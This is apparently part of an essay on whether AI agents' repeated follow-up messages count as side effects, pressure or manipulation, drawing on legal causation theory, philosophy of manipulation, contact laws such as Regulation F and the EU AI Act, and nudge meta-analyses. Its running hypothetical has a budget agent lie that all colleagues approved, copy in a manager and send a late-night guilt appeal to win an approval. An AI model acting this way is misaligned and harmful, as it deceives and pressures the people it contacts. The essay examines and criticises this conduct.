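Some developers limit side effects in an agent's instructions. *Ethics by Configuration* (2026), a study of instruction files for coding agents, found rules that limit the burden on other people in a project. One file allows an agent to open at most ten pull requests a day for each operator so that human reviewers can keep up. A pull request is a proposed change that does not alter a project's main code until someone accepts it, so the cap protects the reviewers' time, which a scheme based only on state changes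 would overlook. Such rules seem uncommon, since wellbeing was by far the rarest ethical principle in the files.

### Free choices and responsibility

A well-known legal argument supports not counting the recipient's choices among the agent's effects. In *Causation in the Law* (1959), the legal philosophers H. L. A. Hart and Tony Honoré consider a man who drops a lit cigarette in dry bracken at the edge of a forest. If a breeze fans the flames and the forest burns, he caused the fire, but if the flames are dying out and a stranger deliberately pours petrol on them, the stranger caused it. Hart and Honoré thought people usually stop tracing causes back when they reach a free, deliberate and informed act.

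On this view, the colleague who approves a budget is like the stranger with the petrol. The colleague knew what approval meant and could have refused, so any harm from a careless approval is the colleague's doing, and the agent only provided the opportunity for it. Permission schemes that treat recommendations as harmless until a person acts on them seem to rely on similar reasoning.

But the colleague approved because of the agent's messages, whereas nothing the smoker said led the stranger with the petrol to act. Hart and Honoré treated inducement as a separate relationship that can make one person responsible for another's act. Broadly, the second person must understand what the first said or did, act partly because of it, and form the intention to act only afterwards. Unless the first person merely gave advice, they must also have intended the second to do the act. A successful reminder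 can meet all these conditions. Whether or not software can intend anything, the head of finance wanted the approval. The fourth message is an easier case. A colleague who has been told a lie isn't acting on full information, so even on Hart and Honoré's terms the approval doesn't break the causal chain.

The philosopher Joel Feinberg replied to them in "Causing Voluntary Actions" (1966). He argued that an act can be fully voluntary and still be caused by what somebody else did, and that the more predictable the act is, the less reason there is to say it breaks the causal chain. His point is especially relevant to agents because they can send the same message to many people. If one recipient in ten approves without reading, a sender who writes to a thousand people can expect about a hundred to do so. Each of those people chose freely, but the sender could have foreseen the total before sending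 the first message.

The criminal law scholar Sanford Kadish argued in "Complicity, Cause and Blame" (1985) that the law of complicity exists largely because courts do not treat one person as causing another's free act. The law instead holds people responsible as accomplices when they intentionally encourage or help someone to commit a crime, without requiring proof that the crime would not have happened without them. Someone who uses a deceived or coerced person to commit a crime can be treated as having committed it directly. The comparison with follow-ups is limited, because an accomplice's guilt depends on another person's wrongdoing and approving a budget is normally legitimate. It fits better if the agent urges a colleague to skip a check that company rules require.

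Anthropic's *Claude's Constitution* (2026), which describes how the company wants its Claude models to behave, includes a version of the chain-breaking principle. It generally treats direct harms as worse than harms that occur through a third party's free actions. For example, it considers a locksmith who breaks into a house more culpable than one who teaches lockpicking to a future burglar. It also holds Claude to a higher standard for what it does on its own judgement than for what someone explicitly asked it to do.

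These two principles support opposite conclusions about the budget agent. The harm from a careless approval comes through the colleague's choice, which counts in the agent's favour. But the head of finance asked only for approvals, and the agent came up with the lie and the late-night appeal itself. The locksmith comparison also understates the agent's responsibility, because the teacher doesn't need any student to burgle a house, while a follow-up succeeds only if its recipient does what it asks.

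The legal arguments mostly concern whom to blame after something goes wrong, but a permission scheme determines what gets checked beforehand. An employer could hold the colleague fully responsible for approving an unread budget and still want someone to review the agent's messages, because the carelessness was predictable. Even if the recipient's free choice relieves the agent of blame, what the recipient is likely to do can still matter to the scheme.

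### Which effects count in the budget case

The approval is an intended effect, not a side effect, even though it depends on another person's choice. The false belief, the lost evening and any resentment are side effects. An approval given without reading is partly intended and partly a side effect, because the task called for the approval but not for the colleague to skip checking.

The false belief is a side effect here because the task did not call for it, even though the agent may have created it on purpose to get the approval. In everyday speech, a side effect is usually an accident. The omelette example helps to separate acceptable means from unacceptable ones. A colleague has to spend a moment reading a reminder to respond to it, so that moment is like the broken eggs. The lie is more like the vase, because the agent could have kept sending honest messages, even if the approval then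 came later or not at all. *Avoiding Negative Side Effects due to Incomplete Knowledge of AI Systems* (2020) similarly classifies side effects by how severe they are and whether the agent can avoid them while doing its task. The moment spent reading is mild and unavoidable, while the false belief is avoidable and may be serious.

Someone who counts only side effects can easily allow the plain reminder, because its main result is the one the user wanted and the burden on the colleague is small. The weakness of this approach is that the user's wording of the task determines which effects are intended. If the head of finance tells the agent to get the budgets approved before anyone can examine them, the lack of scrutiny is intended, so it isn't counted. The harm falls on the recipient, who has no say in how the user words the task. Counting only side effects suits harms the user failed to foresee,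 but it needs a separate limit on harms the user wants.

Counting all effects closes that gap, because an unexamined approval counts whatever the instructions were. But follow-ups are then penalized for succeeding, so a reminder that everyone ignored would look safer than one that worked. In the invented example, a weight of 3 led the agent to send a plain reminder, which scored 2. Suppose the approval now adds a distance of 2 whenever it happens. Since the reminder works half the time, its expected distance rises from 1 to 2 and its score falls to 5 − 6 = −1. The lie scores even lower, so the agent sends nothing.

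An employer who counts all effects therefore has to decide which are harmful, and whether to judge harm from the point of view of the colleague, the head of finance or the company.

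## When repeated reminders become pressure or manipulation

A colleague who approves a sound budget after a week of badgering may have lost nothing measurable and still have a fair complaint about how the approval was obtained. An employer that counts only harmful effects must therefore decide whether the way someone was influenced is itself a harm. Philosophers disagree about what makes influence manipulative, and they disagree especially sharply about nagging because it is open and often truthful. Legislators have mostly avoided defining manipulation and have instead written rules for particular senders, such as debt collectors and shops.

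### Bypassing reason, trickery and pressure

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry *The Ethics of Manipulation* (2018), which the philosopher Robert Noggle revised in March 2026, starts with an example in which Irving wants Tonya to change her plans. He can choose from ten tactics, including exaggeration, guilt, peer pressure, threatening to sulk and continual nagging. Noggle thinks each could reasonably count as manipulation, and he groups most proposed definitions of the term into three families.

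Accounts in the first family hold that manipulation bypasses a person's reason. Taken literally, this covers hypnosis and subliminal advertising (if they worked as they do in films) but almost nothing that an office agent sends, because a colleague reads each message and decides how to respond. Daniel Susser, Beate Roessler and Helen Nissenbaum defend a more promising version, which equates manipulation with hidden influence that people aren't aware of and couldn't easily become aware of. That describes the fourth budget message well, since the colleague can't see that the claim about everyone else is false. But it leaves out nagging, because people can easily notice when they are being nagged.

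Widening the definition of manipulation to include every influence other than rational argument makes it too broad. Cohen (2025), in *An Elusive Concept*, points out that people smile at clerks to get better service and dress up for job interviews, and hardly anyone would call either manipulative. Michael Klenk, in *(Online) Manipulation*, also objects to defining manipulation as hidden influence, because it would then stop being manipulation once the target saw through it, even by luck. The obvious policy would be to train people to notice manipulation, when the better response is to restrain whoever is doing it. For example, an employer following that policy would train staff to recognize pushy agents but leave the agents unchanged.

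The second family treats manipulation as trickery. On this view, manipulation can trick someone into a false belief, as deception does, but also into an emotion that doesn't suit the situation or into giving too much attention to something unimportant. Even if the team really will suffer, the fifth budget message could therefore be manipulative if it makes the colleague feel far guiltier than a late approval deserves.

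Supporters of this view disagree about whose standard decides what is excessive. In an example from the philosopher Anne Barnhill, which Klenk also uses, a father repeatedly tells his daughter that her parents will be sick with fear if she visits New York. He sincerely thinks she ought to feel guilty, and she cancels the trip. His sincerity means he didn't manipulate her if manipulation requires the influencer to regard the emotion as inappropriate, but it is irrelevant if the test is whether her guilt was actually excessive. The first standard is awkward to apply to an AI agent because nobody can easily establish whether software regards an emotion as appropriate.

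The trickery account also doesn't easily explain how plain repetition can manipulate, since repetition need not create a false belief or a misplaced emotion. Michael Cholbi suggested a solution based on ego depletion, the theory that self-control runs down with use. A worn-down person may form an intention that doesn't match their considered values, and that intention would be the faulty mental state. But ego depletion is itself doubtful. When 23 laboratories tried to reproduce a standard ego-depletion effect in 2016, they found an average effect close to zero.

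Nagging fits best in the third family, where manipulation is a form of pressure that falls short of coercion. Ruth Faden, Tom Beauchamp and Nancy King gave an early version of this view in their 1986 history of informed consent. In their example, a patient isn't convinced that a drug is the best course, but takes it to keep the relationship pleasant because the doctor has made it clear that a refusal would be upsetting. The patient could refuse, but it would be awkward, as it would be for many people who approve a budget to stop the messages.

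This account cannot cover all manipulation, since a lie may put no pressure on anyone, and most of its supporters claim only that pressure is one kind of manipulation. It must also distinguish creating a bad consequence from reporting one. Suppose the finance system will freeze a department's spending on Friday unless a colleague's approval arrives. A message about the freeze makes ignoring the request look worse, but the agent didn't cause the freeze and the colleague would want to know about it. Copying in the manager, however, creates a new bad consequence of not replying.

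Some philosophers combine the last two families by saying that manipulation is either trickery or pressure. That definition covers the cases but doesn't explain what trickery and pressure have in common. Noggle's 2025 answer is that both work by inducing a mistake. Trickery produces a faulty mental state, and pressure produces an akratic choice, one made against the person's own better judgement. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy leaves open whether people will find the claim about pressure convincing, and follow-ups give some reason for doubt. If an agent is going to write every day until Friday, a colleague's decision to approve on Wednesday to get some peace may be sensible. The colleague has then made no mistake in giving in, but may still object to having had to do so.

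### Whether the recipient can resist

Another approach is to consider how hard an influence is to resist. Faden and Beauchamp placed influences on a scale from fully controlling, such as coercion, to not controlling at all, such as rational persuasion, and ranked the cases in between by how resistible they are. What a person can resist depends on their vulnerabilities, so for public policy Faden and Beauchamp preferred an objective test based on how an average or reasonable person would predictably react.

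A poster or cafeteria layout can be judged by its average effect, because thousands of people see it in the same form. An agent writes to one person at a time and may know that person's job title, calendar and past replies. A message copied to a manager might barely bother a senior director but be impossible for a new employee on probation to ignore. If the agent can tell which of them it is writing to, there is little reason to judge the message by its effect on an average recipient.

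Saghai (2013), in *Salvaging the concept of nudge*, tried to make the test more precise. A nudge, he argued, has to leave all the options open and also be easy to resist, which means that a person who doesn't want to go along can refuse without effort. This requires three things:

- the person can become aware of the pressure;
- the person can hold back the response that it triggers;
- nothing in the influence or the circumstances seriously weakens those two abilities.

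Saghai lists time pressure, stress, deference to perceived authority, fatigue, anxiety and distraction among the things that weaken people's ability to resist an influence. He uses the term "behavioural prod" for an influence that works by mental shortcuts similar to those behind a nudge and keeps the options open, but isn't easy to resist. Putting healthy food at eye level is a nudge, while an experiment that planted false childhood memories of loving asparagus to make people want to eat more of it used a prod.

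De Marco and Douglas dispute the first requirement. In their example, Giovanni secretly steers Liliana towards a chocolate pudding. She is tempted, but she thinks about her diet and takes the salad. She resists easily without knowing that anyone is influencing her, so awareness can't be necessary. In a reply to his critics, Saghai (2013) kept the central idea and restated the condition as whether a person can easily resist the attempt to influence them.

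The dispute matters less for reminders because people notice them. The third requirement matters more, since a message sent late at night reaches someone who is tired, and a message copied to a manager invokes the manager's authority. An employer could use Saghai's list almost unchanged to review when and how an agent writes to people.

Saghai's test has two gaps when applied to a series of reminders. It covers one attempt at a time, but five messages in a week could each be easy to ignore and still be hard to ignore together. It also measures the mental effort of refusing but not the consequences. A stubborn colleague may find it easy not to reply and still lose the manager's good opinion. Saghai puts such consequences in a separate category, the disincentive, which makes an option less attractive and may or may not be controlling. And if the colleague has no view about the budget, the test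 doesn't apply, because it concerns whether people could easily refuse if they wanted to.

### Excess and indifference

Both of those approaches start from the recipient, whereas Marcia Baron's *Manipulativeness* (2003) starts from the sender. It uses Aristotle's model, in which a virtue lies between two vices, and treats manipulativeness as a vice of excess. A manipulative person tries too hard to influence others, or does it in the wrong way, at the wrong time, to the wrong people or for the wrong ends. The opposite vice is holding back when one should speak up, such as when a drunk friend is about to drive home.

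Several forms of manipulation that Baron discusses work by pressure, and her approach suits repeated reminders better than the others do because she asks directly how much influence is too much. Cohen, too, lists "wearing the other down" as a manipulative tactic, along with making it uncomfortable to refuse. On Baron's view, an agent can also be at fault for not sending a reminder, for example if it keeps quiet to avoid influencing anyone when a colleague would be grateful for a warning that a deadline is about to pass.

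Excessive influence isn't always manipulation. Someone who keeps offering honest arguments to a person who has asked them to stop is overdoing it, but they aren't manipulating that person. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy makes this objection and adds that coercion is also an excess of influence. An employer may care less than a philosopher about the difference, and the colleague receiving the unwanted arguments would probably like them to stop either way.

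Klenk also looks at the sender but asks something narrower. On his definition, a sender acts manipulatively when two conditions hold:

1. The sender aims to get someone to do, think or feel something by a certain method.
2. The sender disregards whether that method shows the person any reasons they may have for doing so.

To avoid being manipulative, a sender must care whether the message makes good reasons visible to the recipient. It isn't enough that those reasons exist, or even that the sender cares about them. Klenk applies this to push notifications from a meditation app. They aren't manipulative if the designers chose them to show users a reason to meditate, but the same notifications are manipulative if the aim was to raise engagement no matter what.

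The definition covers most sales talk and much of what parents say to small children. Klenk accepts this and replies that manipulation, as he uses the word, isn't wrong in itself. That keeps the definition consistent, but an employer still needs a second theory to decide which manipulative messages are unacceptable. Klenk later stopped calling such influence careless because, as he explains in *Rethinking Manipulation*, the word suggested lazy people when many manipulators plan with great care. He now calls his account the indifference view.

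Indifference is a useful idea for software because it doesn't require malice. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes a hypothetical algorithm that tries many notifications and keeps those that produce the behaviour its owner wants. Such a system could settle on guilt or false urgency without anyone having chosen them. Some philosophers drop the requirement that manipulation be intentional, while others keep it and say that the software only does something resembling manipulation. Another option is to blame designers who took too little care about how the system would influence people. For the budget agent, that would make the head of finance or the developer answerable for rewarding approvals without regard to how the agent got them.

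Klenk suspected that machines might be unable to avoid manipulation, since he thought most of them couldn't grasp causes, let alone reasons. His doubt fits a recommender system better than an agent that writes in sentences. A developer can instruct a language model to explain why an approval matters and to leave out anything that would only add discomfort, and a reviewer can read the draft to check that it did. The colleague gets the reasons whether or not the model *aims* to reveal them, which is a harder question.

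### The five messages under each account

The table applies five of these tests to the budget messages, assuming the colleague is conscientious and does not want to approve the figures without reading them.

| Message | Hidden influence | Trickery | Pressure | Easy to resist? | Indifference to reasons |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Plain reminder | No | No | No | Yes | No, if the agent chose it to inform |
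| 2. Same reminder again | No | No | Slight | Yes | Depends on why the agent repeated it |
| 3. Copied to the manager | No | No, unless it makes the delay look worse than it is | Yes | Less so, because of authority | Probably |
| 4. False claim that everyone else has approved | Yes | Yes | Yes, from peers | No | Yes |
| 5. Late-night appeal to guilt | No | Only if the guilt is out of proportion | Yes | Less so, because of fatigue | Yes, if the agent chose the hour for its effect |

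The lie is wrong on every account of manipulation, and the first reminder can be acceptable on all of them. The accounts differ on the other messages. Someone who thinks manipulation must be hidden would accept four of the five messages, while someone who thinks of it as pressure would start to worry at the second.

The indifference criterion gives the least settled answers because it depends on how the agent chose each message, which the text alone doesn't reveal. The fifth message says the team will suffer. If that's true, it is a reason to approve, so the sentence meets Klenk's standard. But the hour at which the agent sent it adds no reason. To judge whether the agent was indifferent, an employer would need its logs, or a test of which version it sends when a guilt-inducing one and a neutral one are equally informative.

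The third message is harder to judge by looking at the agent. Patricia Greenspan has argued that manipulation is wrong when it violates the terms of the relationship between the two people. On that view, whether copying in the manager wrongs the colleague depends on the office's customs, and a newly installed agent has no information about those customs unless somebody provides it.

In practice, people may not need to agree on a definition of manipulation. Barnhill suggests identifying the particular feature of an influence that bothers people and asking whether influence with that feature is a problem. For the budget agent, the features would be a false statement, a penalty for silence, and contact at an hour when people are tired. A separate rule against each could work.

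### What a word-for-word repeat adds

A request can give someone a reason to act that they didn't have before. *how requests create reasons* proposes that it does so when treating the request as a reason would help the person comply better with a duty to do things of that kind. A colleague has some duty to help the finance department close its books, and the first budget message tells them what would help and when. The second message is identical except that it comes later. On this proposal, it adds something only if it makes the colleague more likely to do what they already had reason to do, most obviously by reminding them.

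A repeated reminder gives the colleague a little new information, which is that the approval is still missing and the sender still wants it. Each repeat adds less, and by the fourth the colleague is not surprised that the agent is still asking. If the repeated message still changes what the colleague does, it does so either by jogging their memory or by making it more unpleasant not to reply.

How the balance shifts between the two depends on why the colleague hasn't answered. Take some invented numbers. Before any reminder there is a 60% chance that the colleague has merely overlooked the approval and would give it on noticing a reminder, and a 40% chance that the colleague has decided to wait or refuse. The colleague notices any given reminder 70% of the time. After *n* unanswered reminders, the chance that the colleague has still merely overlooked the matter is:

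0.6 × 0.3ⁿ / (0.6 × 0.3ⁿ + 0.4)

| Unanswered reminders | Chance the colleague has merely overlooked it |
|---|---|
| 0 | 60% |
| 1 | 31% |
| 2 | 12% |
| 3 | 4% |
| 4 | 1% |

An agent's first reminder is more likely than not to reach someone who needs it. The fifth, even if worded the same way, almost certainly reaches someone who has seen an earlier one and chosen not to act. If it gets them to act, it has probably done so by making that choice harder to stick to.

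The calculation often overstates how informative silence is, because it assumes that everyone who notices a reminder and is willing to approve does so at once. Busy people notice a reminder, put the task off and forget again. Reminders spread over several weeks can therefore stay useful for longer than the table indicates. Five in one afternoon would lose their value faster, because the colleague may have been in a meeting for all of them.

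Repeated reminders aren't pressure when the recipient asked for them, as with a daily alert to take a tablet, because each one concerns a new dose and the recipient isn't resisting. Once a recipient has answered "no" or "not before I've seen the figures", they no longer need reminding. Another identical reminder can then work only as pressure, unless the agent sent it before reading the reply. An agent that still wants to persuade the recipient needs to say something new, such as a response to the request for figures.

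### Numerical limits on contact

Legislators who regulate repeated contact have used all of these ideas in some form, though each law covers only certain senders. The most exact number is in US debt collection. Under Regulation F, which the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau brought into effect on November 30, 2021, a debt collector must not telephone someone repeatedly or continuously "with intent to annoy, abuse, or harass". The regulation presumes a breach in either of two situations:

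- the collector calls a person about a particular debt "more than seven times within seven consecutive days";
- the collector calls again within seven days after a telephone conversation with the person about that debt.

The opposite presumption applies to a collector who stays within both limits, and evidence can rebut either presumption. Six calls in quick succession might still be harassment, and so might one call after the person has asked the collector to stop.

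Even with a limit of seven calls a week, a debt collector could call someone 364 times in a year if the person never picks up. The limit applies per debt, so someone with three debts could get 21 calls a week. It also covers only telephone calls. Emails and texts have no fixed limit, though collectors must offer a simple way to opt out and must obey the general ban on harassment.

Suppose the five budget messages were emails about an overdue consumer debt. Five would be too few to reach the regulation's numerical limit, even if it applied to emails. The third, fourth and fifth messages would each break one of the regulation's other rules, which generally bar collectors from telling an employer about someone's debt, making false statements to collect it, or contacting the person before 8 a.m. or after 9 p.m. These rules would still allow the second message, which is only a repeat.

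Regulation F covers businesses that collect consumer debts, mainly on behalf of others, so it doesn't apply to the budget agent, which a company uses to repeatedly ask its own staff for paperwork. It would apply to an agent that a collection agency used to make its calls, because the agency is still the debt collector whatever software it uses.

### Persistence and requests already answered

The EU's Unfair Commercial Practices Directive of 2005 lists "persistent and unwanted solicitations by telephone, fax, e-mail or other remote media" among the practices that are unfair in all circumstances. The only exception is for enforcing a contractual obligation, to the extent that national law justifies it. The directive doesn't say how many messages count as persistent. In a 2021 case about advertisements that looked like emails in people's inboxes, the EU's Court of Justice held that the ban applies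 if the messages are frequent and regular enough to be persistent and the person hasn't consented to them. It left the national court to decide how frequent is enough.

The directive also prohibits aggressive practices more generally. A practice is aggressive if its harassment, coercion or undue influence significantly impairs the average consumer's freedom of choice and leads, or is likely to lead, the consumer to a transaction they wouldn't otherwise have made. Authorities must consider the "timing, location, nature or persistence" of the conduct. Undue influence means exploiting a position of power to apply pressure, even without a threat of force. This comes close to the pressure account of manipulation, with Faden and Beauchamp's average person as the standard.

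The directive covers only traders dealing with consumers, so it could apply to a shop's agent that kept emailing a customer about an abandoned basket. It doesn't cover the budget agent, because that agent isn't selling the colleague anything and the colleague is acting as part of their job.

The Digital Services Act comes closest to treating a repeated request differently once someone has answered. Article 25 bars online platforms from designing or operating their interfaces in ways that deceive or manipulate users, or otherwise seriously impair their ability to decide freely. One of its examples is repeatedly asking people to make a choice "where that choice has already been made", especially through disruptive pop-ups. The example appears in a list of practices on which the European Commission may issue guidelines, so it illustrates the general ban and isn't a separate offence. Since June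 2026, EU countries have also had to regulate manipulative interfaces for financial contracts made at a distance, and repeated requests are one of three practices their measures can address.

Article 25 has applied to platforms in general since February 2024, but it covers less than its wording suggests. An online platform is a service that stores what its users provide and makes it available to the public, such as a social network or a marketplace. Small companies are largely exempt, and the article does not apply to practices that the consumer directive or data-protection law already covers. It probably would not cover an agent's messages in a private company channel. It might well cover a social network that built an agent into its interface to keep asking users for access to their contacts.

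The European Commission wants to close some gaps in consumer law with a Digital Fairness Act. It held a public consultation on deceptive interfaces, addictive design and unfair personalisation from July to October 2025, and in its work programme it scheduled a proposal for the last quarter of 2026. The European Parliament and the member states would still have to agree on a text, so the plan places no duties on anyone yet. Because the act is a consumer measure, it is unlikely to include rules about messages between colleagues.

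### Harassment and harmful manipulation

Laws that don't depend on a sale or a debt can apply in an office. In England and Wales, the Protection from Harassment Act 1997 forbids a "course of conduct" that amounts to harassment and that the person responsible knows, or ought to know, amounts to harassment. The conduct must occur on at least two occasions if there is a single victim. Harassment includes causing alarm or distress, but a person has a defence if their conduct was reasonable in the circumstances.

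The Act requires only two occasions, far fewer than seven calls, but it sets a high standard for the conduct itself. In *Majrowski v Guy's and St Thomas's NHS Trust* (2006), the House of Lords accepted that an employer can be liable for harassment that an employee commits at work. Lord Nicholls added that irritation and some upset are part of daily life, and that the conduct must be "oppressive and unacceptable" and serious enough to be a crime. The five budget messages are easily a course of conduct, but they are probably not serious enough to meet that standard. Months of late-night messages threatening disciplinary action might be.

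The courts have already dealt with persistent automated messages. After Lisa Ferguson left British Gas for another supplier, the company kept sending her bills for money she didn't owe and threats to cut off her gas. British Gas argued that a computer had produced the letters, but in 2009 the Court of Appeal refused to throw out her claim and rejected the idea that a large company isn't responsible for what its computer system sends. In 2013 the same court upheld an award of £7,500 to Amanda Roberts, whom Bank of Scotland had called 547 times about her accounts. A company that let its agent pester a colleague would therefore gain little by arguing that no employee wrote the messages.

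The EU's AI Act is the only one of these laws written with AI systems in mind. Article 5(1)(a), which has applied since February 2, 2025, prohibits AI systems that use "subliminal techniques beyond a person's consciousness or purposefully manipulative or deceptive techniques". The prohibition takes effect only if several further conditions hold:

- the technique has the aim or the effect of materially distorting someone's behaviour;
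- it does so "by appreciably impairing their ability to make an informed decision";
- the person takes a decision they wouldn't otherwise have taken;
- the decision causes that person or others significant harm, or is reasonably likely to.

The Act covers companies that use AI systems as well as those that sell them, and the recipient needn't be a customer, so an employer in the EU couldn't avoid it by showing that the messages were internal. The Act can apply even if nobody intends the harm. The Commission's non-binding guidelines, published in February 2025, distinguish manipulation from lawful persuasion that is open and respects people's autonomy. They also include a practice's cumulative effects when assessing whether the harm is significant, which matters for a series of messages that are each mild.

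The false fourth message is plainly deceptive, and if the colleague approves the budget because of it, most of the conditions could be met. The exception is significant harm, because routine approval of a reasonable budget harms nobody very much. A twentieth honest reminder may cause real distress, but a lawyer would have to argue that repetition is a manipulative technique and that it impaired the colleague's ability to make an informed decision, even though the colleague had all the information from the start.

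The table gathers the rules by what sets them off and whether they cover a company's agent.

| Law | Main trigger | Agent chasing a colleague | Agent chasing a customer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Regulation F (US) | Number of calls per debt, plus banned methods | No | Only when collecting consumer debts for a debt collector |
| Unfair Commercial Practices Directive (EU) | Persistence without consent, or aggressive methods | No | Yes, if the customer is a consumer |
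| Digital Services Act, Article 25 (EU) | Manipulative platform design, such as repeating a settled question | Probably not | Only within an online platform's interface |
| Protection from Harassment Act 1997 (England and Wales) | At least two occasions that together amount to harassment | Yes, if grave enough | Yes, if the customer is an individual and the conduct is grave enough |
| AI Act, Article 5(1)(a) (EU) | Manipulative or deceptive technique and significant harm | Yes, if the harm is significant | Yes, if the harm is significant |

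These rules do little for the colleague, because those with low thresholds protect only consumers and debtors, and ordinary nagging at work doesn't meet the high thresholds of the rules that protect everyone. Perhaps legislators left this gap because they assumed that colleagues could sort it out among themselves. That assumption was more reasonable when sending each reminder took a little time and was slightly embarrassing.

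### Counting messages, judging methods and measuring harm

A limit on the number of messages is easy to check. Software can block an eighth call without any information about the debt or the person, and a regulator can verify compliance from the phone records. But the limit treats all messages alike. A weekly limit of seven would allow all five budget messages but block an eighth message that corrected a mistake in the seventh. It also encourages senders to use the whole allowance or switch to a channel that isn't counted. Regulation F partly addresses these problems by treating its limit as a presumption, which makes the rule more flexible but less certain.

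Rules about method, such as the bans on false statements and on contact at night, apply to the first message and to every later one, including the fourth and fifth budget messages. To apply them, somebody has to read the message, or at least know when it arrived and who received it. The rules also miss the difficult case, where the messages are repeated but each one is true, polite and sent during the day.

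People ultimately care about harm, and a test based on harm can account for the combined effect of several messages, even when no single message would reveal it. But the colleague's distress or careless approval usually becomes visible too late to help decide whether to send the next message, if it becomes visible at all, and a person who gives in quietly may never report it. The test is therefore better suited to compensating Ferguson and Roberts than to deciding when an agent should stop.

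The Digital Services Act's example and the consent rule in EU consumer law suggest using what the recipient has said as a trigger, which is easier to apply than harm and more sensitive than a count of reminders. An agent can usually recognise a refusal in a written reply, and after that, another reminder can no longer be justified as helping the person remember. But much of the pressure falls on people who don't refuse. A junior employee may stay silent because saying no to the head of finance's agent feels like saying no to the head of finance.

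Since August 2024, employees of larger Australian companies have had a right to ignore contact from their employer outside working hours, unless ignoring it would be unreasonable. Small businesses came under the same rule a year later. Employers can still send late messages, but they can't punish someone for leaving them until morning, which removes some of the pressure to reply.

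## How much nudges and reminders change behaviour in field experiments

If follow-ups barely change what people do, it matters less whether a permission scheme counts that influence. Researchers have tested nudges in hundreds of trials but disagree about whether the average nudge has any effect. The evidence is clearer for reminders, the nudges most like an agent's follow-ups. A text message reminder usually gets a few more people in every hundred to act, and it works best on people who already meant to.

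### The dispute over the average nudge

Mertens, Herberz and colleagues (2021) pooled the results of more than 200 publications, with about two million participants, in a meta-analysis called *The effectiveness of nudging*. The studies measured things as different as calories eaten and money saved, so the researchers converted each result to Cohen's d, the difference between the nudged and comparison groups divided by the standard deviation. The average was 0.45, later corrected to 0.43. If d is 0.43, the average nudged person does more of the desired thing than about two thirds of the people who weren't nudged.

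The average effect in published studies is reliable only if those studies are a fair sample of all the studies run, and publication bias can make them unrepresentative. Suppose a reminder truly raises the share of people who act from 30% to 32%. In a trial with 100 people in each group, chance variation is large enough that a difference must reach about 13 percentage points to be statistically significant. With 10,000 people in each group, 1.3 points is enough. If researchers write up only significant results, every small published trial will show an effect at least six times the true one.

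Mertens and colleagues found signs of this bias, since small studies tended to report larger effects. They judged it moderate and based most of their analysis on uncorrected figures. Maier, Bartoš and colleagues (2022), in *No evidence for nudging after adjusting for publication bias*, thought it was severe and reanalysed the data with a method that combines two kinds of correction:

- A selection model estimates how much less often unimpressive results get published, and gives more weight to the ones that did. If one non-significant trial in ten appears in print, each of those has to stand in for ten.
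- A regression relates each study's effect to its margin of error, then extends the trend to an imaginary study so large that chance plays no part.

The method runs many versions of both and averages them, giving more weight to the versions that predict the data best. The last two columns of the table convert d into approximate percentage points for an act that 30% of people would do unprompted. The "Assistance" category includes reminders.

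| Type of nudge | d before correction | d after correction | Points before | Points after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All | 0.43 | 0.04 | 18 | 1.5 |
| Information, such as comparisons with neighbours | 0.25 | 0.00 | 10 | 0 |
| Structure, such as defaults | 0.58 | 0.12 | 25 | 5 |
| Assistance, such as reminders | 0.22 | 0.01 | 9 | 0.4 |

The title of the reanalysis is easy to misread, because the corrected data don't settle whether nudges as a whole have an effect. They fit an average effect of zero about as well as one above zero. When Maier and colleagues used only the most precise estimate from each study, the average rose to 0.11 and the evidence slightly favoured an effect. But for assistance nudges, the data fit an average of zero about nine times better than one above zero.

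The corrections can also lower the estimates too much. They treat large effects in small studies as a sign of bias, but small studies may use stronger methods, such as talking to participants face to face, which is expensive with thousands of people.

### Whether an average means anything

In *Meaningless Means #1*, Simmons, Nelson and Simonsohn (2022) reject both the original average and the corrected one. Among the reminder studies, whose effects averaged 0.29, they looked up those with the smallest and largest effects. The smallest came from Danish canteens that labelled a vegetarian meal "dish of the day". Four of 37 students chose the meal with the label, compared with seven of 47 without it, and individual students were not randomly assigned to the two groups. The largest came from a trial that texted teenagers twice a day about going to bed. Among all 46 participants, the texts had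 no clear effect on sleep, but the meta-analysis included only a favourable result for the 20 who were white.

Neither study provides much evidence about chasing a late approval. The biggest effect in the collection came from a cafeteria study in which people served larger portions of pasta ate more of it. The researcher who ran that study told Simmons and colleagues that it involved no nudge.

Replication Index's *What is the Effect of Nudging?* (2026) objects that the correction methods assume true effects follow a symmetrical bell curve. About 91% of the published estimates are positive, so a curve centred near zero implies that many nudges backfired and went unreported. It is also possible that few nudges backfire, most do very little and some work well. The published data are consistent with both explanations. On the blog's reading of Maier and colleagues' model, the nudges that work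 in the intended direction have an average d of 0.26.

That figure is less encouraging than it sounds, because if effects vary at all, the ones above zero will have a positive average even when the overall average is zero. An employer benefits only by knowing in advance which messages will be in the successful half. Still, the objection is right that a near-zero average doesn't show that any particular reminder fails. Maier and colleagues also found that effects varied widely and accepted that some nudges might work.

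Larger reviews have since found a similar pattern. *Emotion Beyond Bias* (2026) summarises a second-order meta-analysis by Hu and colleagues, which pooled 14 earlier meta-analyses covering 1,638 studies and found an average effect of d = 0.27. One correction for publication bias put the average at 0.29, while another, for the tendency of small studies to report large effects, reduced it to 0.004. Kaiser, Kloidt and colleagues (2025), in *A Meta-Meta-Analysis of Behavior Change Interventions*, combined 269 meta-analyses of randomised trials, some of them about financial incentives or training in decision-making. Their average effect fell from 0.173 to 0.063 after correction but stayed above zero. Hardaker, Asanov and colleagues (2026) studied measures against climate change that don't pay people, and found no evidence of an average effect after adjusting for publication bias.

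### Every trial from two government units

A more direct way to deal with missing studies is to find an organisation that kept all of its results. DellaVigna and Linos (2022), in *RCTs to Scale*, obtained complete records, including failed trials, from two "nudge units", teams that test behavioural ideas for government. The Office of Evaluation Sciences works with US federal agencies, and the North American office of the Behavioural Insights Team worked mainly with cities. DellaVigna and Linos analysed 126 randomised trials with a comparison group and a yes-or-no outcome, such as whether someone paid a bill. About 23 million people took part, mostly by receiving a letter, postcard or email.

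The average nudge raised the share of people who acted by 1.4 percentage points, from a base of about 17%. Half of the nudges raised it by 0.5 points or less. In 26 comparable trials from academic journals, the average increase was 8.7 points, from a base of 26%.

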